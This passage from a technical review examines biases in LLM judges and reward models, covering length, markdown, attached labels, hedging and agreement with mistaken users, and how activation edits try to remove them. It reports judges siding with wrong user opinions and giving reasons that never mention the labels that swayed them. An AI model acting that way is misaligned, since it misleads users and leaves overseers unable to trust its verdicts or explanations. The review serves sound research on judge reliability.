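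The copying test doesn't isolate length, because pasting an answer three times also makes it tiresome to read. GPT-4 may have rewarded the length but penalised the repetition more. The experiments show that desirability and information both affect the win rate, but not that their effects are additive. Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, since a surprising but irrelevant fact raises it. The main experiments used one judge, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, though Hu and colleagues also report results with others. In Soumik's padding test, Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini models preferred longer versions that were meant to contain no new facts, so added information can't explain every judge's preference for longer answers.

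The distinction still changes what counts as an error. If a judge prefers a longer answer because it mentions a drug interaction that the shorter one left out, the preference is correct. It is an error only if the judge would also have preferred the longer answer without that content, or if the user wanted a brief answer.

Zarei and colleagues' results on length show how hard it is to separate verbosity bias from a justified preference for more informative summaries. At first, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and winners were 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the models rewrite every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. They treat the drop as the removal of verbosity bias. But 13 words is enough to include another finding from the article, so some of the original preference may have been good judgment, and the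 length limit removes that advantage too.

The same problem affects the search for a length direction. The difference in means between long and short answers will reflect how much information they contain as well as their length, so projecting it out could make the judge insensitive to missing content.

### Verbosity in five reward models

Fein and colleagues reduce this problem by using school maths questions, where they can keep correctness fixed. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question 100 times and chose one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length (averaging 171 and 184 words). The same model then wrote a much wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words, as a third answer.

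They measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version of the correct solution and then with the wordy version. If length didn't affect the model's scores, the two accuracies would be equal. The table gives accuracy before and after they projected out the direction that separates wordy from concise correct solutions.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
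|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model performs at chance when answers are similar in length, so its 83.7% on wordy answers reflects a preference for length rather than competence. The edit removes that preference, but the model still can't do the maths.

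The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B was right 81.2% of the time with concise answers, but when the correct solution was wordy, it preferred an incorrect one in nearly half of cases. Removing the direction reduced the accuracy gap between concise and wordy answers from 25.0 points to 6.4, with no loss of accuracy on concise answers. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Part of the original penalty might have been justified, because a small model can introduce mistakes or confusing steps when it stretches a solution to nearly three times its length.

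A single direction captures length better in some models than in others. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish wordy solutions from concise ones, and the AUROC was at least 0.996 in all four newer models. After they removed one direction, a new classifier performed almost at chance in AllenAI-Llama-8B (0.509) but still reached 0.770 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The smaller model evidently encodes length along several directions, so removing one leaves some of the information in place.

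### From maths questions to other prompts

Fein and colleagues tested whether a length direction from school maths generalises by applying it to RewardBench 2, which includes chat and safety questions. For the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between an answer's reward and its length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, so the direction did generalise.

The correlation rose in the newer models. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it went from 0.267 to 0.305, which was reported as not significant. (The confidence interval printed for 0.305 doesn't contain 0.305, so one of the figures must be a misprint.) In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it rose significantly, from 0.369 to 0.441.

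Fein and colleagues expected the edit to raise the rewards of long answers, because these models penalised wordy answers on the maths questions. On RewardBench 2, however, the models' rewards already increased with length, and the edit strengthened that relationship. The edit could still have removed a length penalty if longer answers in this benchmark are often better and the models had under-rewarded them. But the same numbers would result if the edit had introduced a preference for length.

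The correlation between reward and length can't show whether a reward model favors longer answers, because it pools answers to different questions. Essay requests get longer answers than yes-or-no questions. If a reward model tends to give essays higher scores, its rewards will correlate with length across the benchmark even if length doesn't affect how it scores two essays on the same topic.

The edit lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because they had set a margin of five points. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which the edit had helped most on wordy maths answers, fell from 79.8% to 77.9%.

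### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Developers often use a reward model to choose among several answers to the same prompt, so length bias matters in practice if it affects that choice. To test this, Fein and colleagues used a small Llama model to generate 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 maths questions. For each test, they estimated new length directions from separate prompts.

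The table shows the average correlation between reward and length within each AlpacaEval prompt, before and after the edit. It then shows how often answers chosen by the edited model beat those chosen by the original, after a statistical correction for length. The last column is the share of chosen maths answers that were correct.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Accuracy, maths |
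|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → +0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → +0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → +0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The edit moved every correlation towards zero, and on AlpacaEval it improved the choices of four models. Average maths accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the DeBERTa model accounts for all of that gain. The other four models had little length bias to correct, because their rewards barely correlated with length within a maths question (at most 0.03 in either direction). The large penalties in the earlier test may appear only when an answer is far longer than the model would normally write.

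AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation moved closer to zero on AlpacaEval, but its choices became significantly worse. Fein and colleagues built the direction for this test by contrasting the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt, without controlling for content. The direction may therefore have included information mass, which could explain the worse choices.

They also compared their edit with an existing method that corrects rewards for length across all prompts at once. On AlpacaEval, that method cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The average within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116, so a developer who checked only the pooled figure would have thought the bias was gone when it wasn't.

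### Removing length from prompted judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram made a similar edit to prompted judges. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream to predict length, used its weights as the length direction, and projected out the resulting subspace. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11. They don't explain the scale, but positive values presumably mean a preference for longer answers, in which case the edited judges slightly preferred shorter ones.

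A change of sign means that the edit did more than remove the judges' use of length, or that something else had been counteracting it. The probe's direction may have mixed length with another feature. In the toy judge described earlier, projecting out a mixture of length and quality turned a bonus of 0.5 per unit of length into a penalty of 0.3. Or the judges may have had a separate penalty for filler, which their preference for length outweighed until the edit removed that preference. The −0.11 has no margin of error, so it might also be partly noise.

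Weakening the edit could bring the average to zero. If the effect is proportional to strength, this would take about 79% of the full projection, enough to produce 0.41 of the total change of 0.52. But an average of zero could again hide errors that cancel, with the judge too generous to some long answers and too harsh on others. Padding and truncation pairs would be a better check because they test for the two errors separately.

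Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that steering along the position and length directions flipped about 67% of verdicts, but this figure is hard to interpret without the rate for random directions of the same size. In their results, directions taken from one judge also shifted the scores of another, which suggests that judges represent these cues in related ways.

When they removed the length subspace, agreement with human labels did not change. This is reassuring about side effects, but if length had been causing many of the wrong verdicts, removing it should have raised agreement, at least on benchmarks where the shorter answer is usually right. The edit may have corrected some verdicts and spoiled as many others, or the judges may have kept making the same mistakes because of other cues. Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths, where most models depended less on length but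 only one made better choices. So far, removing a length direction has changed judges' preference for length more reliably than it has improved their accuracy.

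## Formatting, tone and attached labels

Soumik gave five judges two versions of each answer, one in markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias score is calculated like Soumik's padding score, with the markdown version in place of the longer answer. Averaged over both orders, the score was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

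People showed a much weaker preference for markdown. Two annotators read 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, equivalent to a score of about +0.14. On the same pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is uncertain because one annotator was Soumik, the two agreed on only 53% of pairs, and with only 60 verdicts the true rate could be about 45% to 70%. Even so, the judges at the top of the range clearly chose markdown more often than these readers did.

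Some of the preference for markdown may be justified, since headings and lists are probably more useful in a derivation than in a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on maths questions, but their scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. Thirty pairs across five topics are too few to check whether human readers follow the same pattern.

Newer judges rarely choose a wrong answer because of its formatting. Yin and colleagues added typeset equations and step headings to wrong answers to school maths problems, and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 97.6% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. This is compatible with Soumik's result, since a judge can use formatting to break ties and still ignore it when one answer is wrong. But ties matter a great deal when a benchmark ranks strong models whose answers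 are often about equally good.

### Markdown inside reward models

No published study appears to have traced the preference for markdown inside a prompted judge. The closest work is *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. It used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 answers in markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words.

To find where the models represent the markup, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a long list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Its training loss is

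$$\lVert h - \mathrm{Dec}(f) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. Together they are meant to make each feature stand for something recognisable, such as a bullet point.

Sun and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were on markdown than on plain text, and by how consistent that difference was across the 500 pairs. They then set the top ten to zero while the reward model ran. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the Hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

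Most of the candidate features were in layers 1 to 3, but this doesn't show that the preference forms there. The search stopped at layer 9 because the autoencoders came from the base Llama model and didn't rebuild the reward models' activations well in later layers. The early features probably register the asterisks and hash signs, and the model could turn that information into a higher reward much later.

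An edit that hides the markup this early also resembles deleting it from the text, which a developer can do without access to the model, so the edit would need to work better than deletion. Unlike deletion, it also has the side effect of changing rewards through the rebuilt activations, by 0.65 to 1.14 depending on the layer, even when no feature was set to zero. A fair test of the ten features would therefore compare the edited model with one that uses rebuilt activations but keeps every feature.

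### What seven cues cost

For prompted judges, the main evidence from model internals comes from Xu and colleagues. They tested tone, length and five kinds of label or citation, but not markdown. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, had a pool of six models answer them, and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each cue. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

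The table gives the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers 5.84 on average.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer consensus | Most reviewers approved | −0.46 | Most reviewers disapproved | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Positively viewed social group | −0.19 | "Known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Authority | Invented citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
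| Length | Slightly wordier | +0.16 | Shortened | −0.60 |
| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" in front | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" in front | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Sarcastic or gloomy | −0.07 |

Tone hardly mattered, even when the rewrite complained about "wretched, damp moss" in an answer about a forest. Invented citations hardly mattered either, which seems to conflict with the large authority bias Yin and colleagues found. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer over a wrong one with fabricated citations in only 78.8% of cases, and Gemma 4 did so in about half. Gemma's errors probably aren't due to missing knowledge, because it scored 92.8% on questions from the same benchmark when the wrong answers were worded assertively instead. But Yin and colleagues surrounded a false claim with citations,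 institutions and jargon, while Xu and colleagues added a single reference to an otherwise unchanged answer.

In all seven judges, unfavourable labels lowered scores more than favourable labels raised them. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3-14B). The average gain was at most 0.24, even excluding the two favourable labels that lowered scores. The judges had room to give higher scores, because the prompt reserved 7 and above for exceptional answers and their averages were between 5 and 6.

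Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias in people. The reviewer-consensus result has another possible explanation, because a note saying that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful also lowered its score. The judge may give praise and criticism equal weight but lower the score whenever a reviewer note is present. A penalty of 1.01 points for the note, with 0.55 added for praise or subtracted for criticism, would produce exactly the observed changes of −0.46 and −1.56. The penalty can't apply to every attached note, since "carefully revised" raised scores. A neutral note, giving the number of reviewers but not their opinion, would help separate the two explanations.

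### Estimating a direction for each cue

Xu and colleagues recorded the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B at every layer, at the last token before the score. They kept the pairs in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected way, and used them to estimate a direction in activation space by six methods. Three methods summarise the differences between cued and clean activations, using the mean, the geometric median (which outliers affect less) or the first principal component (the line along which the differences vary most). The other three are classifiers that separate clean activations from the cued activations farthest from them.

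Within each group of three, the methods found nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91 (1 means identical directions). Between the groups, the similarity was only 0.55 to 0.65, an angle of roughly 50 to 57 degrees. This similarity is far above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the two groups' directions share a component, but they are not the same.

A single direction also leaves out much of the variation. At layer 25 of Llama, the first principal component accounted for 39% to 47% of the variance in the differences, depending on the cue, and the first five together accounted for 83% to 89%. Xu and colleagues therefore describe each bias as a subspace of three to five dimensions, although they steer along only one direction at a time.

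### Steering towards and away from the bias

The next table shows how far Llama's scores shift after each of four unfavourable cues and after steering on clean inputs. The shift is measured as the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points one set of scores would have to move to match the other. "Another cue's direction" is an average over the directions for the other three cues.

| Cue | Text of the cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
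|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer consensus | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across the six cues in the random-direction test, the estimated directions had 5.9 to 11.1 times the effect of random ones. Directions estimated for other cues had about 40% to 45% as much effect as the cue's own direction. Part of each direction therefore seems to be specific to its cue, and part may just represent a lower score.

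Steering also moved the scores about twice as far as the text of the cue did, because Xu and colleagues searched for the strongest push that met their limits on invalid and reordered scores. These figures therefore don't reproduce the ordinary bias. They also come from steering the last two of Llama's 32 layers. Only the unembedding step follows the last layer, so a push there acts almost directly on the rating tokens and reveals little about how the judge processed the label.

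At layer 15, in the middle of the network, adding a direction for reviewer consensus shifted scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66-point shift from the note itself. This took a push of strength 5.7, compared with 75.75 at the last layer. The layer 15 result is therefore better evidence that the judge represents something about the note that later layers can turn into a lower score.

Steering in the opposite direction on cued inputs closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores, and 45% to 54% on examples that Xu and colleagues had not used to estimate the direction. The comparison method, in which a language model rewrote the answer to neutralise the cue, closed only 9% to 15%. Deleting an attached note would close the whole gap, because the answer is otherwise identical, but Xu and colleagues excluded deletion because a real user wouldn't know what someone had added.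 They present steering as a test of causation, not as a debiasing method.

### Noticing a cue and being biased by it

A judge can represent that an answer has a note attached without the note affecting the score. Much of the geometric evidence from Xu and colleagues doesn't show whether a cue influenced the score or was only represented. A classifier could tell cued inputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.97, although some cues barely changed the scores. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most cued inputs were far from the clean ones, and the clusters didn't match the judge's scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that the separation reflects bias rather than the score, but it could equally reflect the different words in the inputs.

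Fitting the direction only on cases where the score moved doesn't solve this problem. Let $c$ be the average shift in activations that comes from reading the note, and $d$ the additional shift in cases where the score falls. Then

$$\text{mean shift when the score falls} = c + d$$

$$\text{mean shift when it does not} = c$$

The direction computed from the first group alone still contains $c$. Subtracting the second average from the first would leave $d$, although $d$ could also include differences between the kinds of question in each group. Steering separately with $c$ and $d$ would then show whether representing the note is enough to lower a score or whether something else is also needed. The unaffected cases, which Xu and colleagues set aside as uninformative about bias, are the natural control.

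The same problem affects their prediction of which scores would fall. They projected each input's activations onto the estimated directions at every layer and trained a linear classifier on the projections to predict drops of at least one point. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, given only the text and asked to predict whether a judge would lower its score, reached 0.62 on those benchmarks and 0.63 on the whole test set.

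The directions clearly carry over to new subjects, and do so better than a classifier with many more features, which fell to 0.75. But the linear classifier was trained on labelled examples of this judge's behaviour, and GPT-4o-mini was not. The unseen benchmarks also contained the same seven kinds of cue. Disapproving reviewers lowered scores by 1.56 points and a gloomy tone by 0.07, so a classifier that recognised only the kind of cue could predict many of the drops. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison than GPT-4o-mini.

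Attached labels are much easier to trace than length. When a note comes after the answer, the answer's tokens can't attend to it, so their activations are the same with or without the note. The note's whole effect must pass through its own tokens and the ones that follow. A researcher could block attention to the note one head at a time and see which heads carry its effect to the verdict. "GPT-4:" and "GPT-2:" should also give prompts of equal token length, which the circuit-tracing method of Feldhus and colleagues requires. Xu and colleagues did not run these tests.

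### When a label is evidence

A sensible person who couldn't check an answer might think less of it after reading a note that 87% of previous readers found it unhelpful. By Xu and colleagues' definition, any such change is bias, because the note doesn't change the answer's facts or logic.

They tried to justify this with a human test. For each of four cues, three annotators compared 250 clean answers with the labelled versions, and the average ratings were within 0.04 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. However, the annotators saw both versions and could tell that the answers were the same, while the judge saw only one version and couldn't compare them. A test closer to the judge's task would show each annotator only one version and ask for a score out of 10.

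It is also unclear whether the judge saw the question. The formal task description includes a question and an answer, but the printed templates have a place only for the answer. If the judge didn't see the question, it often couldn't have known whether "the answer is (B)" was correct, and a note about previous reviewers would have been some of the best evidence available. The results would then be weaker evidence about judges that can check an answer against the question.

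The effects of some cues varied by subject in a way consistent with the judge using them as evidence. Markers of missing citations lowered scores by 1.25 points on biomedical questions but only 0.42 on commonsense ones, where few people would expect a reference. Reviewer disapproval lowered scores by 2.46 points on commonsense questions and 1.03 on biomedical ones. This difference is hard to defend, since a competent judge should need less help with common sense.

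Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested how labels affect judges that see a question and compare two answers. They took 100 pairs of explanations from the dataset ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, labeled each answer, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but in 42% when the dates were swapped, a difference of 30 points. For stories the difference was 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a difference of 16 points for explanations and 4 for stories.

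The judges may have been using the date partly as evidence, since an old explanation is more likely to be out of date than an old story is to be bad. Gemini chose the first story in 83% of pairs when the labels called it human-written and the other machine-written, but in 61% when the labels were swapped, which is harder to explain. Marioriyad and colleagues rank the source labels from most to least favoured as expert, human, LLM and unknown. Several of the gaps in this ranking are only 3 to 7 pairs out of 100, so the order is less certain than the existence of an effect.

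Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its reasons, so a developer who read them would have had no sign that the labels mattered, whether or not the labels were fair evidence. The output format put the verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. Swapping the labels exposed the effect, and an internal measurement might too.

### Preferences that nobody listed in advance

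All these studies begin with a cue that a researcher already suspects. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) look for preferences without specifying them in advance. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers to prompts with no single correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in each pair.

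They also use a sparse autoencoder, which finds 32 features in the differences between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. A separate OpenAI model produces these embeddings, which are vectors that summarise each answer's text. GPT-5.1 then describes each feature from the five pairs on which it is strongest, and a second model checks the description on 100 other pairs. The method uses only the judges' verdicts, not their internal activations, so it finds properties of the texts that predict a judge's choice but can't show how or whether the judge represents them.

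Eighteen of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the check. Together, the 32 features predicted the judges' choices with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66. Networks trained directly on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but yielded at most six features with reliable descriptions. The readable features therefore leave out much of what determines a verdict, even among properties the embeddings capture.

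Wedgwood and colleagues measure a preference by estimating how much a feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that stressed flexibility and uncertainty. Claude and GPT-5.1 were also about six percentage points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests instead of refusing. These are correlations in ordinary answers, not effects in matched pairs, so another property that often accompanies concreteness could be responsible. A researcher could follow up by making the same answer more or less concrete and looking for a corresponding direction in the judge's activations.

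The results from Reddit need more caution. On 10,418 pairs about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal academic advice and tended to choose against legal answers that pointed to outside resources, while Reddit users favoured those legal answers. But the judge and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. They may really have opposite preferences, since Reddit votes can reward jokes and early replies. The human labels could also have been reversed by mistake. In that case, the true agreement would be about 70%, as on the general dataset, and the reported differences would need recalculating.

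## Confident wording and agreement with the user

LLM judges can favour answers that sound confident or agree with the user, and people call both effects sycophancy. They need separate tests because a researcher can add or remove confident wording without changing the question, but agreement also depends on the user's message. The judge may also process confidence and agreement differently, since it can detect a hedge from the answer alone but has to compare the answer with the user's message to detect agreement.

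The internal evidence on both comes from reward models. Yin and colleagues tested assertive wording on prompted judges, but they changed only the prompt.

### What a hedge costs

Fein and colleagues gave five reward models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, with each answer in two forms. One form stated the answer directly, and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an added hedge. For a model that can do the task, the rewards should follow this order:

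$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A judge should rate a correct answer above an incorrect one, however either is worded. Hedging should slightly lower a correct answer's rating, because the doubt is unnecessary, and raise an incorrect answer's rating, because the doubt is warranted.

All five models broke this order. Hedging the correct answer while leaving the wrong one direct lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

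Projecting out the hedging direction (the difference in means between the two forms) left a penalty for hedging of at most 1.8 points, and in two models hedging had a slight advantage. The table shows results before and after the edit, averaged over the four benchmarks. A model that follows the ideal order scores 100% in every column. The first column covers only questions that the model gets right when no answer is hedged.

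| Reward model | Direct correct beats hedged correct | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 70% → 59% | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% → 63% | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% → 68% | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% → 72% | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% → 65% | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |

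The edit improves the last two columns and worsens the first. This tradeoff is almost unavoidable when removing a direction, because the ideal order requires a model to penalize hedging in correct answers and reward it in incorrect ones, and a model that can't detect hedging can do neither. The edit mostly replaces a strong preference for directness with something closer to indifference.

The edited Skywork-Llama-8B is still somewhat sensitive to confident wording. It preferred the direct form of a correct answer 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 39% of the time on questions it couldn't, down from 98% and 94% before the edit. Fein and colleagues take this to mean that the preference now follows the model's own uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that a hedge may weaken the effect of the answer that comes after it, which would lower high rewards and raise low ones.

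The direction came from one sentence template, so Fein and colleagues tested whether it captured more than that sentence. They looked at 257 pairs of ordinary answers from RewardBench 2 on which the edit had changed the model's choice, and GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, so the direction also responds modestly to other kinds of hedging. Average accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

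The edit had a larger effect on the size of the rewards. In one Skywork model, the average gap between the rewards for good and bad answers shrank from 20.22 to 5.23. This wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants the top-ranked answer, but reinforcement learning can depend on the size of the gap, so the rewards might need rescaling. Such a large change also suggests that the direction overlaps with much else that the model rewards.

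### How much of the direction to remove

A related test measures calibration, or how well stated confidence matches correctness. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated model should favour "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on questions it gets wrong. The table gives the rank correlation between the favoured label and whether the model got the question right, after removing the three labels' directions at different strengths.

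| Reward model | No edit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

A strength of 1 removes the whole component along each direction, so a strength of 1.5 reverses the component's sign and halves its size. This reversal may have made the models favour one label whatever the question, which would explain correlations near zero.

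Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best calibrated before the edit. In a model like that, the reward for claiming high confidence probably reflects real confidence to some degree, and the edit discards that information. Half strength helped AllenAI-Llama-8B and made no clear difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer would have to choose the strength for each model, using questions with known answers.

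### Siding with a mistaken user

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is ..." to the user's message, naming either the correct option or a wrong one. They used only questions on which the model gave the correct option the highest reward when the message contained no suggestion.

The models still agreed with a mistaken user in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a much newer model than DeBERTa, did so in 58%. When the user was right, the four newer models agreed in 84% to nearly 100% of cases, but DeBERTa agreed in only 60%. DeBERTa had answered all these questions correctly on its own, so deference can't explain why it abandoned the answer the user endorsed. Any extra sentence seems to disrupt its ranking, which may account for some of its apparent sycophancy.

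They then tried to remove an agreement direction, estimated by contrasting replies that gave the user's suggested answer with replies that gave another. The table shows the effect on BigBench, a varied set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The first column covers questions the model gets right without a suggestion, and the second covers questions it gets wrong without one.

| Reward model | Sides with a mistaken user | Sides with a correct user |
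|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Wrongful agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, and helpful agreement also fell in all 17. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models' activations mix user agreement with useful signals.

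The fall in helpful agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers sorted the questions so that, without a suggestion, a model gets every question in the first column right and every question in the second wrong. If an edit made the model ignore the user completely, both columns would fall to zero. Skywork-Qwen-8B's 16.0% and 16.8% are therefore roughly what we should expect from an edit that partly removes deference.

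Ignoring the user may not always be desirable. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. A reward model that can't determine the answer itself might do well to accept the user's. But to keep that benefit and still resist mistaken users, it needs some signal of when to defer, such as its own confidence, and deleting one direction can't provide that. A fairer test of collateral damage would check whether the edited model still agrees with a correct user on questions it can answer itself.

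The edit failed more clearly on AllenAI-Llama-8B. On maths questions, it raised the model's wrongful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut its helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%. Removing deference alone couldn't have done that, so the direction must have contained something besides deference.

### Does a failed edit mean that a bias is complex?

Fein and colleagues divide reward-model biases by whether this kind of edit works. They call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases, which a linear edit can reduce. The "high-complexity" biases include agreement with the user and a slight preference for the writing style of particular language models. They describe the division as empirical and don't claim that the first group is strictly linear. They suggest that the second group resists editing because it arises from entangled factors that depend on context.

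A simple example shows why the failed edit doesn't establish this. Suppose a reward model computes

$$\text{reward} = \text{belief} + 2 \times \text{agreement}$$

where belief is 1 for the option that the model thinks correct and 0 for the others, and agreement is 1 for the option that the user named. This model always sides with the user. Agreement has its own axis, and removing it leaves a model that always follows its own belief. Wrongful agreement falls from 100% to 0%, but so does helpful agreement on questions the model gets wrong. By the standard of reducing one without the other, this perfectly linear bias would count as complex.

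The second line of evidence comes from classifiers trained on the final-layer activations. For hedging, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00, which fell to 0.56 or less after one direction was removed. For sycophancy, they reached only 0.49 to 0.77 in the first place. However, the sycophancy classifiers had to distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, rather than agreement from disagreement. Their low scores suggest that the final layer represents the two kinds of agreement similarly. That would make it hard to remove only the unjustified kind, but agreement could still have a single direction.

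The edit could also have failed for more ordinary reasons. Every reply used to represent agreement repeated the answer in the user's message, so the direction may partly encode repeated words. Agreement may also need several directions, as length did in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, even though length was still classed as a low-complexity bias. Whether a bias is tractable also depends on the model. Removing length or multiple-choice position barely affected Skywork-Llama-8B, though both biases are classed as tractable.

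The final layer may also be too late for an edit, because by then the model has combined the user's opinion with its own assessment of the answer. If researchers knew where earlier layers represent the opinion, they could edit it there before the two are combined.

### When a stated opinion takes effect

Several studies have looked for this point in models that were answering questions rather than judging answers, so those models' circuits are only a lead for research on judges.

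In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions with a user's wrong opinion attached, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the opinion changed a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues applied a logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model's preference turned towards the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. They then copied activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Copying the opinion-free activation into the run with the opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the last one, so the result gives little evidence about where the opinion changed the answer.

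Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the arrival of the opinion from the choice of an answer. They used three versions of each question:

1. A plain version, which the model answers correctly.
2. A version with a wrong opinion, which the model adopts.
3. A version with no opinion, in which the correct option and a wrong one exchange letters. The model's answer changes from, say, "D" to "B", but it is still correct.

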